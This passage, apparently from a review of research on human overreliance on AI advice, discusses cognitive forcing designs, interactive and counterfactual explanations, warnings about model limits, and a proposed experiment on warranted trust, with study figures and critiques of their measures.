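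The comparison with written routes is the most useful one for interactive explanations. The written version gave the same route as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), so only the effort of using the information differed. People with written routes relied on wrong suggestions about as much as people with no explanation. However, Vasconcelos and colleagues recruited the written group later and compared it with people from the first experiment, so assignment to the groups was not fully random.

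Another 15 people saw wrong routes with the part beyond the wall marked in blue, and none of them accepted a wrong suggestion. That result isn't a realistic target, because a system that could detect its own illegal move would not need to recommend that exit.

Money also affected whether users caught errors. If the model has a 20% chance of being wrong, a reliable check is worth up to 10 cents per maze when the bonus is 50 cents, but only a fifth of a cent when the bonus is 1 cent. In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, a right decision earned 5 pence and the model was wrong in 30% of cases, so even a perfect check would have been worth only 1.5 pence. Participants may have had little reason to look for mistakes, whether or not they could have found any.

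### How far to rely on each kind of answer

Interaction can help users find out what a model does more quickly. TalkToModel's users, for instance, found facts in half the time they needed with a dashboard. But the answers vary in how accurately they describe the model, and even an accurate description doesn't show whether the prediction is correct.

A what-if query returns the model's actual output for the input the user enters. If the officer lowers Ana's loan to 12,000 euros and gets 55%, the model predicts 55% for such an applicant, provided the screen runs the bank's version of the model. He can check a counterfactual the same way, by entering debts of 6,000 euros and checking that the model returns the stated 48%. The query wouldn't show whether a smaller change would have been enough.

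Feature importance is less direct. Fok and Weld point out that LIME and SHAP only approximate how a model makes its predictions, but a chart of a linear model's actual weights, like the one in the admissions experiment, is exact. Even an accurate score is easy to misread. Ana's 18 points for debts are relative to the average prediction, so paying off her debts wouldn't necessarily lower her risk by 18 points. Paying off just a third of them lowers it by 14.

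A chatbot's summary can repeat any error in the underlying explanation and add new ones by misinterpreting the question or misreporting the result. These errors are hard to notice. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, warn that language models can present made-up content as fact in the same fluent and often confident language they use for everything else. Showing the original number or chart beside the summary would let users catch a misreported number without rerunning the query.

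The usefulness of the select form depends on what the user can open. In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, the documents were more useful than another chart about the model would have been, because they contained evidence about the claims. Better controls usually lower c in the formula, while outside evidence raises q.

### Thinking before accepting advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested cognitive forcing with 199 people on Mechanical Turk. For each photographed meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a substitute with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of meals and suggested substitutes, with figures for carbohydrates and flavour as the explanation.

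Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, in one version with the AI's confidence when it was uncertain. Three other designs used forcing:

- Participants decided first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- They waited 30 seconds for the suggestion.
- They saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button, a simple version of "select".

Each participant used two of the study's designs. The table pools the two immediate designs and the three forcing designs, and its accuracy figures cover only the choice of which ingredient to remove.

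| Measure | No AI | Immediate explanation | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Trust in the suggestions (1 to 5) | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Would like to use it often (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Found the system complex (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

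Forcing reduced overreliance from 64% to 48% (p = .003), but people still did much worse on these meals than people without AI. When the researchers also counted the choice of substitute, overreliance was 30% with immediate explanations and 26% with forcing, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first is better than waiting or clicking.

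Catching more errors didn't raise accuracy across all the meals. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time with immediate explanations and 67% with forcing. The extra caution under forcing seems to have led people to reject some good advice, and Vasconcelos and colleagues likewise describe forcing as having reduced reliance on correct predictions. Forcing also took more time, since a 30-second wait on each of 13 questions adds six and a half minutes to a study that took 15 on average.

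It is less certain that forcing designs lower user satisfaction. Buçinca and colleagues write in their abstract that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. But only the complexity ratings differed significantly between forcing designs and those that showed explanations immediately. Participants who trusted the AI more did tend to perform worse on the meals it got wrong.

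Buçinca and colleagues also report that forcing helped people who enjoy mental effort (a high "need for cognition") more than others. On the complete task, their accuracy when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11%, while the rise from 3% to 6% among other people was not significant. But on the choice of ingredient alone, both groups improved by similar amounts, from 8% to 29% for the first group and from 9% to 26% for the second.

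Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 participants in which three cognitive forcing designs failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations about the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. The failure was clearest among people with a low need for cognition. *Who Does What?*, a study of the roles people give language models in decisions, cites work in which forcing may have made people defer more to automation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can increase mental load, lower performance or reduce trust.

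In *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) note that several studies attribute the apparent gains from having users decide before seeing the AI's advice to closer agreement with the AI, including when it is wrong, rather than to more critical thinking. Everyone in the loan experiment by He and colleagues decided first, but the groups with explanations still accepted most of the model's mistakes. Adding a chatbot that questioned users' reasons made no measurable difference.

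In Cau and Spano's experiment, 288 people judged eight loan requests and saw the AI's advice immediately. Counterfactual explanations improved their accuracy overall, even though people found them harder to understand than other explanations. But with counterfactuals, participants also relied more on the AI when it was right, so the improvement isn't evidence that counterfactuals helped them catch errors. Participants' need for cognition made no significant difference to accuracy.

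### Telling people about a model's limits

Designers could also warn people about a model's weaknesses before they use it. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 418 people in the UK saw a model's assessments of skin lesions. Each of the 15 cases came with a melanoma score, a score for how reliable the prediction was and a map of the parts of the image that had influenced it. The researchers based this display on an interactive tool but deliberately made it static.

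Before the task, one group saw no example predictions. A second group saw two confident predictions, a third saw two uncertain ones, and a fourth saw one of each. The fifth group also saw one of each, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the prediction. The researchers also assigned each person to one of five sets of cases, and the model's accuracy varied between sets.

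People seem to have understood the warning, based on a check of what they knew about the model's limits (p < .001). But its effect on trust was small and inconsistent. Ratings of individual predictions differed between the group that received the warning and the group without examples, but general trust in the system didn't differ once the researchers accounted for people's prior attitudes. The fairest comparison is between the warned group and the group that saw the same kinds of examples without the warning, and those two groups didn't differ significantly.

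Ventura and colleagues measured calibration as the distance between people's ratings and the model's performance on the cases they were shown. For trust in individual predictions, the set of cases people saw explained about 31% of the variation in this distance, and the instructions explained another 3%. The researchers conclude that people seem to have noticed how good the predictions in their set were.

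That conclusion is doubtful, because the measure would produce such a result even if nobody noticed anything. If everyone rated their trust at 70 out of 100, the distance between trust and accuracy would be 10 points for a set where the model is 80% accurate and 20 points for one where it is 50% accurate, so the set would explain all the variation in distance. The trust ratings themselves are a better guide. The set explained only about 6% of the variation in trust in individual predictions and 0.2% in general trust.

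Trust also didn't become better calibrated over the 15 cases. This is unsurprising, since participants never learned the true diagnoses and most couldn't have judged a lesion themselves. Participants didn't accept or reject any advice, so the experiment provides no evidence about whether a warning reduces overreliance.

### A direct test of warranted trust

The skin-lesion study varied the quality of the predictions people saw, but not whether they could interact with the explanation. The Robex experiment varied both, but its groups were small, and people who adjusted their answers could get information that the others couldn't.

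A direct test would cross good and bad models with static and interactive explanations. The result to look for is whether interaction widens the gap between people's acceptance of the two models' advice:

gain = (interactive, good − interactive, bad) − (static, good − static, bad)

The invented figures below show why acceptance of the good model isn't enough.

| | Accept the good model's advice | Accept the bad model's advice | Gap |
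|---|---|---|---|
| Static explanation | 70% | 55% | 15 points |
| Interactive explanation that helps people judge | 75% | 40% | 35 points |
| Interactive explanation that only persuades | 80% | 65% | 15 points |

The persuasive version does best with the good model, but its gain is zero, while the helpful version's gain is 20 points. By a rough calculation, detecting a 20-point gain would take about 200 people per group if each made one decision, and detecting a 10-point gain would take nearly 800. Fewer people would be needed if each made several decisions. The cases should also include many different errors.

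To give everyone equal information, the researchers could show each person in the static groups a replay of the questions and answers from an interactive user who had the same model. But someone else's questions may be hard to follow, and a designer would never offer customers a replay. Two more groups could see the best fixed page the researchers can write, to test whether interaction is worth having in practice. Another two could get the model's advice with no explanation, to test whether either kind of explanation is better than advice alone.

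The result could depend on which flawed model the researchers use. If they train it on scrambled repayment records, a few what-if queries may show that higher debts lower the predicted risk, and the officer will see that something is wrong. If the model instead has outdated records for some applicants, no query will reveal the problem, and he can catch it only when the file contains evidence like Ana's letter. The test should therefore include both kinds of flaw, and files with and without such evidence.
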